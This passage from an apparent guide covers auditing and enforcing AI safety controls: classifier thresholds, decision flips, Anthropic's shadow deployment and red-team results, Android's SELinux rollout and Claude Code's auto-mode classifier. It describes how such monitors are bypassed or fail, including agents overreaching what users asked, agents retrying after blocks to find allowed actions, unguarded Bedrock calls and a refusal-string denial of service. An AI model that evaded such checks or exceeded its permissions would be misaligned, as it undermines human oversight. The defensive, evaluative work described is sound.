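| LogOnlyDecisionFlips | Requests whose outcome would have changed | Estimating the disruption |
| LogOnlyEvalIncomplete | Requests that AgentCore only partly evaluated | Judging whether the other counts are reliable |

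Suppose an audited rule matches 400 requests and would flip the decision on 30 of them. Rules already in enforcement block the other 370, so enforcing this rule would block 30 more requests, some of which may be real attacks.

AWS calls flips the key signal for promotion and says that a sustained zero means the rule will not block current traffic. That doesn't show the rule works, because a misspelt tool name would also produce zero flips, and so would a month in which nobody tried the attack the rule targets. The team should send a request that the rule ought to catch and confirm that the count rises by one. Wu came to distrust silent checks after finding that 67 of them in the same system had been executing empty strings for months. Wu's test disables each detector in turn and confirms that a known bad example then gets through.

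Even a working rule with zero flips has been tested only on traffic from the audit period. If a new customer arrives next month with a different kind of refund, the rule may block that refund on the first day.

Incomplete evaluations can hide a serious failure. In *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, Jinno (2026) wrote one rule for two model services, one on Bedrock and one on Azure. AgentCore accepted the rule and listed it as active, but could not evaluate it for the Azure service, so it refused every request to that service, including ordinary ones. Writing a separate rule for each service solved the problem.

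Jinno saw the refusals immediately because enforcement was on. In audit mode the requests would have gone through. AWS warns that results may be missing when an evaluation is incomplete, so the flip count could have stayed at zero even though enforcing the rule would block an entire service. With PayPal's spending rules, too, an evaluation error denies the request under enforcement but only adds a log entry in audit mode. If a control will fail closed, the team should count every failed evaluation as a block.

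### When several audited rules go live together

AgentCore tests each audited rule against the rules that are already active, but not against the other audited rules. The separate flip counts can therefore be an inaccurate measure of the effect of promoting several audited rules at once.

Suppose one new rule forbids large refunds and has 300 flips, while another forbids refunds to new accounts and has 200. Together they would block between 300 and 500 requests, depending on how many large refunds go to new accounts.

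Rules that grant permission complicate this further. Suppose a company adds a second refund tool, and no active rule permits it yet, so AgentCore denies all 1,000 requests to it. The team audits one rule that permits the tool and another that forbids refunds to new accounts, which make up 150 of the requests. When each rule is tested alone, the permission shows 1,000 flips because it would allow every request, and the prohibition shows none because AgentCore already denies those requests. If the team promotes both, 850 requests go through and the prohibition blocks the other 150, even though it showed no flips in the audit.

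Flip counts are also misleading when a new rule will replace an old one. While the old rule is active, the new one may have no flips because the old one already blocks the same requests. Once the team deletes the old rule, requests that only the old rule blocked will get through, and the flip count won't have included them.

To measure the combined effect, the team can use the traces to work out the outcome of each request under all the new rules. If the gateway does not enforce anything yet, it is easier to mark all the rules active and leave the policy engine in log-only mode, as Kanno did with the refund rule. Each trace then shows the decision under all the rules together. On a gateway that is already protecting something, putting the engine in log-only mode would switch off the existing protection.

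### Labelling a sample

To count false positives, someone has to decide which flags were wrong. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) points out that in practice, safety is often defined by what the deployed classifier flags, even though the classifier's policy may differ from the operator's. Reviewers therefore need their own written policy. They should label each request before seeing the classifier's score, because they may otherwise defer to it. It also helps to have two people label some of the same requests, since frequent disagreement suggests that the policy is unclear.

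Some flags will remain unclear after review. Wu's protocol excludes them from the precision figure, but reporting a range is more informative. If reviewers judge 60 of 100 flags right, 30 wrong and 10 unclear, precision is between 60% and 70%.

An AI model can label far more requests than people can, but it also makes errors. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to break a version of its classifiers and used a model to grade the results. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the grader refused to grade about 1% of the submissions, and 10% of those for one of the eight questions. If a labelling model refuses the most harmful text, dropping those cases will make the traffic look safer than it is.

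Wu's AI judge once reported that an intact document was cut off, because the judge was given only the first 2,000 characters. The judge now has to quote the words that support each accusation, and the program discards any quotation that does not appear in the document. People should still check a random sample of the labels, including some "harmless" ones.

### Setting the threshold

AWS suggests starting with a plausible threshold, such as 0.7, and collecting scores in audit mode. A team with a labelled test set can calculate precision and recall (the share of harmful requests that the control catches) at each possible threshold. If the team has no test set, AWS advises labelling samples with high scores (0.8 to 1.0), low scores (0 to 0.2) and ambiguous scores in the middle (0.4 to 0.7).

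The samples need weighting, because most traffic gets low scores. Suppose a jailbreak classifier scores 100,000 prompts and the team labels 600 of them:

| Score | Prompts | Labelled | Harmful in the sample | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and above | 200 | 100 | 60 | 120 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 1,800 | 200 | 5 | 45 |
| Below 0.4 | 98,000 | 300 | 0 | Between 0 and about 980 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the classifier flags 200 prompts, of which 60% are harmful. At 0.4, it flags 2,000, of which 165, or 8%, are harmful. A team that pooled its labels would find 65 harmful prompts among the 300 it labelled above 0.4 and wrongly report a precision of 22%.

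Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.4 blocks about 45 more harmful prompts and about 1,755 more legitimate ones, or 39 legitimate prompts for each harmful one. The sample is almost no help in estimating recall, because finding nothing harmful in 300 low-scoring prompts is still compatible with 1% of all low-scoring prompts being harmful, or 980 prompts.

AWS's instructions could mislead a team in two ways. First, one passage says that every request produces a score, but the description of the metric mentions only rules that matched. If AgentCore records scores only for matches, the team can't use an audit at 0.7 to learn what would happen at 0.5. It can check by sending a harmless prompt and looking for its score. If there is none, it can audit with a very low threshold. Second, AWS's example lowers the threshold from 0.7 to 0.65 in the same command that starts enforcement, so the flips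 counted at 0.7 leave out every request that scored between 0.65 and 0.7. It is safer to change the threshold first, watch the new flip count for a few days and then start enforcing the rule.

Scores also vary between attempts and between languages. Jinno sent a violent threat in Japanese four times, and the guardrail blocked it three times, probably because the score was close to the default threshold of 0.2. The team should therefore send borderline prompts several times. Jinno also found that Japanese text tended to score lower than English, so a threshold chosen from English traffic might protect Japanese users less. The team should look at each language separately.

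Anthropic's researchers decided how much disruption was acceptable before choosing thresholds for their classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried many combinations of thresholds for one classifier on prompts and another on answers. They kept the combination that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. One limit allowed the classifiers to raise the false positive rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The limits were needed because an earlier prototype that put robustness first refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

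### Anthropic's month of shadow traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public results from auditing an AI safety control. The paper reports a "shadow deployment" in which a new version of Anthropic's classifiers ran on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

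The system works in two stages. First, a probe checks every exchange as the model writes its answer, using a calculation on the model's internal activity that takes very little compute. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier built from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also reads the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

During the month, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one in 100 escalated exchanges ended in a flag. The audit also let the researchers measure how much computing power the system used, since the second stage uses a lot and the amount depends on how much traffic the probe escalates. The new system needed about one-eighth of the computing power of an earlier two-stage version without a probe.

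The 0.05% flag rate includes both correct and mistaken flags. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, instead describes it as the rate of refusals on harmless queries. That works as an upper limit, because even if every flag was wrong, the system flagged only about 0.05% of harmless traffic.

A flag rate doesn't measure whether the classifiers stop attacks, so the researchers tested that separately. They paid people to look for jailbreaks, and those people made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. The researchers counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The table compares the new system with earlier ones.

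| System | Production traffic refused | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Single classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two stages, no probe | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Two stages with probe | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The new system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but that rate is based on one discovery, which is weak evidence. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The researchers had also replaced half the questions and changed the rewards between the first tests and the last. Its low cost and a flag rate that stayed low are stronger reasons to favor the new system.

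### Why the earlier system has two refusal rates

Cunningham and colleagues say the new system's 0.05% is far below the earlier classifiers' 0.38%, but they also list the earlier design at 0.073%. The 0.38% and 0.073% figures come from different systems and different measurements.

The 0.38% comes from Sharma and colleagues. They measured how much the classifiers raised the share of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations that ended in a refusal, compared with the model alone. Those classifiers covered only chemical weapons. When they used the same method with rules for a wider range of weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of production traffic.

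The 0.073% is the share of all production queries that Cunningham and colleagues' later version of the design refused in its first week, and a conversation can contain many queries. That version covered the wider range of weapons, but they had set its thresholds so that it refused only 0.1% of WildChat.

Anthropic's summary reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Measured against 0.073%, the drop is about 32%, which is the fairer comparison, although the two systems guarded different models at different times. The thresholds also give a good reason to audit on live traffic. The researchers set both the earlier design and the single classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but in production they refused 0.073% and 0.038% respectively.

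### How much a clean audit proves

Suppose a control flags none of 6,000 benign requests. Its true false positive rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of no false positives in *n* independent requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. With 6,000 requests, the team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.05%.

| Benign requests with no false positive | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) |
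|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A single false positive in 6,000 requests raises the limit to about 0.08%. The limits also assume that the requests are independent. If all 6,000 come from one customer's nightly job, they provide little evidence about other customers' requests. A tool that agents call 20 times a day takes 300 days to reach 6,000 calls, so for rarely used tools the team will have to rely on written test cases.

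Small samples can also make a real increase look like chance. The 0.38% rise in refusals amounted to 19 of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic reported that it was not statistically significant. If the model alone refuses 2% of conversations, or 100 in 5,000, two separate samples of that size would differ by 19 or more refusals roughly one time in six, even if the classifiers had no effect. An audit can do better because the log can show both what happened to a request and what enforcement would have done to it. The team can then count the changed outcomes directly, as AgentCore's decision flips do.

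#### Most flags may be wrong even if the control is accurate

Suppose ten in a million exchanges are harmful, and a control flags 500, including nine of the harmful ones. It has caught 90% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flagged only 0.049% of the benign ones, but only nine of its 500 flags, or 1.8%, are correct.

The same control would look very different on a test set in which half the prompts were harmful. It would still catch 90% of the attacks and flag 0.049% of the benign prompts, so more than 99.9% of its flags would be right. A team can carry recall and the false positive rate over from a test set if the examples are realistic, but it has to recalculate precision with the share of harmful requests in its own traffic:

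precision = (recall × harmful share) / (recall × harmful share + false positive rate × benign share)

A control with a precision of 1.8% may still be worth enforcing if the harm is severe enough, but at that precision a small sample can mislead the team. If reviewers label only 50 of the 500 flags, they have nearly a four in ten chance of finding no real attack, and they may conclude that the control is useless. With only 500 flags, it is better to label them all.

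#### Small error rates add up over a session

An agent may make 100 tool calls in one task. Anthropic gives a false positive rate of 0.4% per call for Claude Code's auto mode. At that rate, the chance of at least one false block in 100 calls is 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 33%, if the errors are independent. To keep that chance below 5%, the rate has to be about 0.05% per call. Showing that a control is that accurate would require about 6,000 benign calls without a false positive.

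In practice, the errors probably cluster on particular customers. If they do, fewer sessions contain a false block than the formula predicts, but the affected users can hardly work. Counting the logged sessions with at least one false positive is more reliable than using the formula.

### What audit mode cannot show

The log does not show which exchanges contained harm that the control failed to flag. In the example of a million exchanges, the one missed attack is among 999,500 unflagged exchanges, and a reviewer who reads 3,000 of them at random has a 0.3% chance of finding it. Wu's results show why a log with few flags is weak evidence that little harm occurred. In offline tests, the observer's fixed rules caught all six examples of the failures they were written for, but none of four new kinds. Of the 24 past incidents that Wu studied, 16 left no evidence in the text that such an observer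 could have read. The only ways to estimate what a control misses are to attack it, plant known attacks in test traffic, or compare it with a detector that makes different mistakes.

Audit mode also cannot show how attackers will adapt once the control blocks them. Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025, run with its classifiers enforcing, gives some idea of how they might. The 339 people who got past at least one question made more than 300,000 attempts. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a jailbreak that worked on every question, although Anthropic had not changed the classifiers. Real attackers would lack the quick feedback that participants got from the automatic grader, so a real attack might take longer.

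Some audits influence the people being observed. While PayPal tries out a new spending limit, users can see how close they are to it and may cut back before it takes effect. This is useful for a budget, but showing users their jailbreak classifier scores would help attackers practise evading it.

An audit also misses faults in how the system acts on a verdict. During Anthropic's earlier paid tests, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a bug that let the system send up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier had flagged the answer. The classifier was right each time, so a log of its verdicts would have contained no errors.

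With agents, enforcement would have changed the session from the first flag onward. Suppose an agent emails customer records to an outside address, and the control flags the call. In audit mode the email goes out, and the agent sends 20 more, so the log has 21 flips. Under enforcement, the agent might give up after the first refusal, try 50 different wordings, or upload the records to a website that the control does not check. The 21 flips do little to predict any of these outcomes. The first flip in each session is the most reliable, because until then the agent has behaved as it would have under enforcement.

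To learn how agents respond to being blocked, the team can replay flagged sessions in a test environment with copies of the real tools and refuse the first action the control would have blocked. It can then count how many agents finish the task by a permitted route, stop and ask for help, keep retrying, or look for a way around the control.

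## Moving to enforcement and checking that it holds

After an audit, someone has to decide whether the figures are good enough to start blocking. Like Wu, the team should set its conditions for enforcement before it sees the results, and preferably before audit mode begins.

### What to write down in advance

For the company in the earlier worked example, whose agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, the conditions might look like this:

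| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Tolerated false positives | 4% of legitimate calls overall, 10% for any one customer |
| Least detection rate | 80 of 100 seeded attacks |
| Owner | One named engineer, with a deputy |
| End date | 30 days after the audit starts |
| If the date passes without a decision | Agents need a person's approval for refunds until the owner decides |

Costs should determine the tolerated false positive rate. The 4% here is just under the break-even rate calculated earlier for harmful calls that cost $5,000 each.

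Seeded attacks are attacks that the team sends to test whether the control flags them. Nothing stops them in audit mode, so they need to run on test accounts and copies of the tools that move no real money. Someone who did not tune the control should write the attacks. Ten attacks are too few, because a control that catches only 70% of attacks has a 38% chance of catching at least eight out of ten. Its chance of catching at least 80 out of 100 is about 2%.

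The last row of the table matters most if the owner leaves or loses interest. Cloudflare's weekly firewall rules start acting automatically unless the customer intervenes, which is reasonable for a vendor that can watch a rule on many customers' traffic. In a company with one deployment, automatic promotion could enforce a control whose logs nobody has read, while automatic removal would reward the team for ignoring it. It is better to leave the control in audit mode and restrict what the agents may do, so that the people who want the agents to work have a reason to press for a decision.

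### Ways to enforce gradually

A team can move rules to enforcement one at a time, starting with those that prevent serious harm and rarely flag legitimate work. AWS warns that a mode change in AgentCore takes a few seconds to apply, so a test sent immediately may still run under the old mode.

Another way is to block only the requests with the highest scores. In the earlier example of a jailbreak classifier, the team can block at a score of 0.8, where most flagged prompts are harmful, and keep logging the prompts between 0.4 and 0.8 while it improves the classifier. In AgentCore, the team would write an active rule at 0.8 and a log-only rule at 0.4. The log-only rule's decision flips would then count only the prompts between the two thresholds, which are the extra prompts the team would block by lowering the active threshold to 0.4.

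Enforcement can also be extended one group of users at a time. In Wazuh's Lumen, an administrator can assign an enforcing policy to a computer that is still in monitoring mode, then see how many interactions the policy would have blocked in the last 24 hours. Wazuh notes that this number is always zero under the default policy, which only logs, so a zero is reassuring only after the administrator has assigned the enforcing policy. Many companies start with their own employees, who complain quickly and forgive mistakes. But employees' requests may be very different from customers', so the next group should include some customers of each main type.

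Enforcing on a small share of traffic is the best protection against an outage. At 1% of the company's 100,000 daily calls, a false positive rate of 0.4% produces about four false blocks a day. If the true rate is 8.5%, there will be about 85, and the team will notice on the first day. The team can also compare this traffic with the rest, which is still in audit mode, to see whether enforcement makes agents retry more or finish fewer tasks, which an audit alone cannot show.

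If the team first enforces the control on only a share of traffic, it should choose that share by customer account rather than by request. If the control acts on a random 10% of requests, an attacker who sends the same request twice has a 99% chance of getting it through at least once. Choosing by account prevents this, unless the attacker opens more accounts. With either method, most attacks still succeed until the share is large, so the team should increase it within days unless something goes wrong.

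### Responses milder than a block

A milder response makes each false positive cheaper, but most also stop less harm.

| Response | Effect on a legitimate user | Effect on an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | One extra click | One extra click |
| Masking | The text may lose a detail the task needs | The secret stays hidden, but the request continues |
| Asking a person | A wait, perhaps overnight | Fails unless the person approves out of habit |
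| Rerouting to a weaker model | A somewhat worse answer | Gets whatever help the weaker model can give |

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rerouted flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8 and told users each time. It did the same with suspected attempts at distillation, which means training a competing model on Fable's answers. Rerouting makes sense when the danger comes from abilities that only the stronger model has. It would not help with an oversized refund, which a weaker model can issue just as easily.

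Because a false positive usually only made the user's answer somewhat worse, Anthropic could start by rerouting almost all biology questions and narrow the control later. It rewrote the classifier's rules with more detailed exemptions for harmless uses, retrained it, and in August reported about 85% fewer biology reroutes in its tests. Anthropic acknowledged that the model was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development, so even this milder response seriously restricted people doing that work.

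Rerouting also needs more engineering than a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface have to switch rerouting on, or their users get a refusal. Users also get a refusal if the weaker model is overloaded, so the company needs spare capacity on both models. After one reroute, later requests in the same conversation go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. A single false positive can therefore affect many answers, and a team that counts only flags will underestimate the disruption. It should count the answers that came from the weaker model.

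#### Why users need to see the response

At launch, Anthropic treated requests for help developing advanced AI models differently from other requests. Fable 5's safeguards made the answers less effective without telling the user. Anthropic's terms of service already ban using Claude to build competing models, and Willison (2026) quotes the company as wanting to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but Fortune (2026) reported critics' objection that users could get a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. The day after the launch, Anthropic told Fortune that it would switch to visible rerouting that week.

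Secrecy helps against attackers, because an attacker who sees a refusal knows to try other wording. But users cannot report a false positive they never notice, so the team loses one of its main sources of corrections after promotion. A developer might also spend days looking for a bug in their own code. Legitimate users would find an outright block easier to deal with, even though the hidden response is meant to be milder.

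### Android's move to enforcement

Android phones use SELinux, the access control system described earlier. It sorts a phone's processes into groups called domains, each with its own rules. Google could enforce the rules for one domain while others stayed in permissive mode, SELinux's audit mode.

| Android version | Release | State of SELinux |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 and earlier | Before July 2013 | Off |
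| 4.3 | July 2013 | Permissive for every domain |
| 4.4 | October 2013 | Enforcing for four domains, permissive for the rest |
| 5.0 | Late 2014 | Enforcing for every domain, more than 60 in all |

The Android Open Source Project, which publishes Android's code and documentation, confirms this sequence. *Security Enhancements (SE) for Android* (Smalley, 2014) describes the NSA's side of the work in more detail. In Android 4.3 every domain was also "unconfined", meaning its rules allowed nearly everything. Permissive mode logs only what the rules would deny, so the logs could show little about what a strict policy would break. The release was probably more useful for showing that SELinux could run on ordinary phones without disrupting them.

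In Android 4.4, Google began enforcement with the programs that install apps, manage the network, manage storage and start every app. These programs are powerful, and their jobs are fairly predictable. Apps are much less predictable, and their domains only logged denials. On one Google phone, the Nexus 5, 4 of 48 domains were both confined and enforcing in version 4.4.2. By the time of Smalley's talk, 43 of 61 were in the development code.

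Google's developers could enforce the other domains before the rules for them were ready. An unfinished domain was permissive in test versions of the software, so that developers could see the denials, and enforcing but unconfined in customer versions. It is therefore accurate to say that Android 5.0 enforced everything, but that doesn't mean every domain had tight rules. Google was also reducing what unconfined domains could do, and it tightened the policy again in Android 6.0.

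Samsung moved to enforcement faster than Google. Its Galaxy S4 came out in April 2013 with SELinux in permissive mode, and an update in October enforced the rules for every domain and left only two unconfined. Samsung had adapted the policy for its own phones, while Google's policy had to work on many manufacturers' hardware.

Google also made it hard for manufacturers to return to permissive mode. Android Open Source Project's *9.7. Security Features* forbids permissive domains on phones, including domains that a manufacturer adds. A phone in permissive mode fails Google's compatibility tests, according to Android Open Source Project's *Implement SELinux*. LineageOS's *Working with SELinux on Android* dates this requirement to Android 5.0.

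An Android tool can turn each logged denial into a new permission. The Android Open Source Project's *Validate SELinux* warns against accepting the results without reading them, and gives an example in which the tool would let a storage program write to the kernel's memory, "a glaring security hole". An AI team can make the same mistake if it adds an exception for every flag until no new flags appear.

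### Demotion

The command that returns Android to permissive mode works only on development versions. But an AI service needs a way to return a control to audit mode in production, because its traffic changes daily and a new model or customer can make a control that had worked well block legitimate work.

Moving a control back to audit mode helps when its verdicts are wrong, but not when it is too slow or uses too much server capacity, because it still evaluates every request in audit mode. In those cases, the team has to switch it off or have it check a smaller share of traffic.

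Before moving the control to enforcement, the team should set a trigger for considering whether to turn it off, for example a block rate three times its usual level for 15 minutes. The trigger has to use the block rate because nobody can label false positives that quickly. But the block rate also rises during a real attack, and an attacker could flood the control with bad requests to try to get it disabled. The engineer on call should read about 20 blocked requests before deciding whether to turn off the control.

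The smallest change that solves the problem is best. If one customer's nightly job is failing, the engineer can exempt that job. If one rule is wrong, the engineer can raise its threshold, give it a milder response, or demote only that rule. In AgentCore, a demoted rule stays in place and keeps recording, so the team can see what the rule no longer blocks.

If the engineer on call moves a control back to audit mode without anyone else's approval, only the control's owner should be able to extend the change beyond a few hours. After a week, the decision should pass to someone outside the team who is responsible for the harm the control prevents. Whoever extends the change should state what it will cost. In the worked example, at $5,000 per harmful call, the tuned control saves $7,500 a day, so leaving it in audit mode by mistake for 30 days costs $225,000. While the control is in audit mode,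 the company can require a person's approval for the riskiest actions. Once the fault is fixed, the control should return to enforcement on a small share of traffic while its owner is at work, because an automatic return at 3 a.m. could restart the problem.

Demotion can also miss parts of a system. In version 2.10.0 and earlier of Lumen's agent, the program on each employee's computer, the switch to monitoring affected only the main component. Four others, including the browser extension, kept blocking. Administrators with these older versions also need to assign the log-only policy.

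### Checking that a control is enforcing

The most direct check is to send a harmless request that the control must block. For the refund rule, this could be a $2,000 refund to a test account. The tester should check the account balance as well as the log, since audit mode also records a denial but doesn't block the refund. A second request, for $500, should succeed. If both fail, the control may be refusing everything. The test should run every hour, with an alarm if either result is wrong.

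The test request should stay private. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that Anthropic once published a string that always triggered a refusal, and that anyone could halt an application by planting the string in text it would read. Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026. A fixed test also shows only that blocking works. The team needs to repeat the seeded attacks with new examples to learn whether the control still recognises attacks.

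Next, the assessor should list the mode of every rule and look for a higher-level switch that overrides the rules' modes, such as AgentCore's engine mode. On Android, the global setting can also mislead because the usual command prints "Enforcing" even if some domains are permissive, so the assessor needs another tool to see each domain's mode. Lumen's status line handles this well. If the console is holding a computer in monitoring mode, it shows monitoring as the actual mode and lists separately what the policy would do.

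Requests can also bypass the control. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Invocations without Guardrails Detected by a Single User* (2024) is a ready-made alert for this. It searches the logs for calls to Bedrock models with no guardrail identifier and reports any user with more than five. The description mentions a one-minute window, but the query groups calls only by user, so it counts them over the whole period it searches. The alert would miss someone who needs only one unfiltered answer, as well as calls that use a guardrail in detect mode, which has an identifier but blocks nothing. An application that checks its text separately, through InvokeGuardrailChecks, could trigger the alert by mistake. Elastic also expects false alarms from people testing new models.

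Alarms should also cover every demotion, threshold change and reduction in the share of traffic. Ordinary error monitoring is not enough, because a blocked request may not count as an error. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that refusals arrive as successful responses, so developers have to count them separately.

Each of the common failures leaves a sign that an assessor can look for:

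| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| A higher-level switch cancels enforcement | The test refund succeeds, but the log shows a denial |
| Calls bypass the control | The refund tool's own records contain payments with no matching verdict |
| The control fails open under load | Verdicts of "error" increase at the busiest hours |
| The threshold is too high | The fixed test request fails as it should, but seeded attacks succeed |
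| A renamed tool no longer matches a rule that forbids it | The rule's matches fall to zero on the day of a release |
| The control blocks one customer's normal work | That customer's block rate jumps while the average hardly moves |
| Someone forgot a demotion | The list of modes shows a log-only rule past its end date |
| The weaker model is overloaded | Reroutes fall and refusals rise at the same time |
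| A demotion missed some components | Computers set to monitoring still record blocks |

### Stating the mode in public claims

The Android Open Source Project's *Security Enhancements in Android 4.4* announced that "Android now uses SELinux in enforcing mode". The global setting was indeed enforcing, but readers could not have known from this statement that enforcement applied to only four domains. A public claim about a safety control should state the control's mode and how much of the system that mode covers.

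In one test of Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the classifiers prevented any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks. It also said that it had set the classifiers to block requests instead of rerouting them, and that it had not tried to evade them. Both conditions affect how far the result applies to ordinary use, where Opus 4.8 would have answered the rerouted requests and might have made some progress.

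Outside testers faced a similar problem when they measured Fable 5's abilities. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis saw reroutes to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks in its main index and published a score that mixed the two models. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Two sets are more useful because readers can see how much the safeguards affect the result.

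Developers who report a detection rate should also report the false positives that come with it. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and flags harmless coding requests more often. The company gave no figure for the extra false positives, so readers cannot weigh them against the detection rate. The 99% figure also applies only to that technique. Anthropic later published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to block and allow, which lets outsiders test their broader coverage.

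For the company with the refund agents, a complete claim might be: "Since 1 March, this control has blocked tool calls it classifies as harmful, for all customers. In last month's test, it stopped 84 of 100 new attacks. It blocks about 2% of legitimate calls, and if the control breaks, refunds stop."

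## Making a control the default for every user: Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It used to ask the user for approval before nearly every step that could change something. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to approve those steps. Anthropic offered auto mode to volunteers in March 2026, and by the end of September it was the default for almost everyone who uses Claude Code interactively.

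Anthropic rolled out auto mode as an opt-in replacement for manual approval. The classifier could block actions from the first day for anyone who switched it on, so this was not an audit-mode rollout. An audit usually measures how much a new control would disrupt work that nobody is checking. Because a person was already checking each step, Anthropic had to show that the classifier was at least as good as that person.

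### How the classifier decides

Many actions in the launch version don't go through the classifier, according to Anthropic. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without a check, and it follows most of the rules a user has set to approve certain commands in advance. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review them later in the project's version history. The classifier checks the rest, including web requests, edits outside the project and shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system.

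The check has two stages. In the first, a model answers yes or no without any reasoning, under an instruction to lean towards blocking. If it clears the action, the action runs at once. If it flags the action, the model reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Only the last instruction changes between the stages, so the system can reuse most of its earlier computation. The earlier worked example borrowed some of Anthropic's error rates for this system. The full results cover three sets of actions:

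| | Legitimate calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes about 95% of the false alarms. It can only release actions that the quick stage has flagged, so it cannot reduce the misses.

In the 52 real cases, the agent tried to do more than an Anthropic employee had asked. A miss rate of 17% is nine cases, and with so few, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% does not match a whole number of cases, so it is probably an average over several runs. The set contains only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so it excludes overreach that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on that.

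In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the code's shared history, which the user never mentioned. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix worth its side effects.

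The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. The agent therefore cannot talk the classifier into allowing a dangerous action, and instructions in a hostile web page cannot reach the classifier directly. But if the agent cancels job 123, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. A separate program scans incoming content for hostile instructions and warns the agent about them.

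When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is supposed to look for a safer way to do the task. In one case at Anthropic, the agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the agent asked the user what to do.

After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In the launch version, an unattended run ended at that point because nobody was there to ask. Anthropic's documentation from November describes a looser rule: Claude Code refuses the action but lets the run continue. An agent that keeps trying after being blocked therefore has more chances to find something the classifier will allow.

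Auto mode fails closed when no verdict arrives. Anthropic can also turn it off from its servers, and new sessions then start with manual approval. Few of the controls described earlier have such a good fallback, because nothing replaces most of them when they are switched off.

### From preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for the Team plan. Users had to switch it on, and administrators could forbid it. Anthropic presented it as a safer alternative to a setting that skips all permission checks, but still recommended using it in isolated environments.

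Anthropic then made auto mode available to more users but kept it optional. *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (Anthropic, 2026) announced it for the individual Pro plan. In June it reached Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, where customers had to set a special variable before they could choose it (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic removed that requirement in July.

Anthropic made auto mode the starting mode for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A week before the switch, it stopped charging these subscribers for the classifier's share of their usage. If users had to pay for each check, they would have another reason to turn auto mode off.

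Enterprise customers and people who reach Claude through a cloud platform kept manual approval longer, so that their administrators could review the change. Anthropic planned to switch them within about a month, but it took a few weeks more. According to Anthropic's release notes, the change came on 25 September for the cloud platforms and 28 September for every plan. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the software on 12 November, confirms that interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan.

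Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start with manual approval, as do unattended runs. On 29 September, Anthropic made auto mode the starting mode for many unattended runs on cloud platforms, but it had reversed this by mid-November. An unattended run now refuses any action that needs approval unless its operator has arranged for approval in advance or chosen auto mode. This is safer when nobody is watching, though it may have broken some jobs that relied on auto mode.

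On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, again for the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before the change reached their organisations, but gave no date.

### Users switch off a control that asks too often

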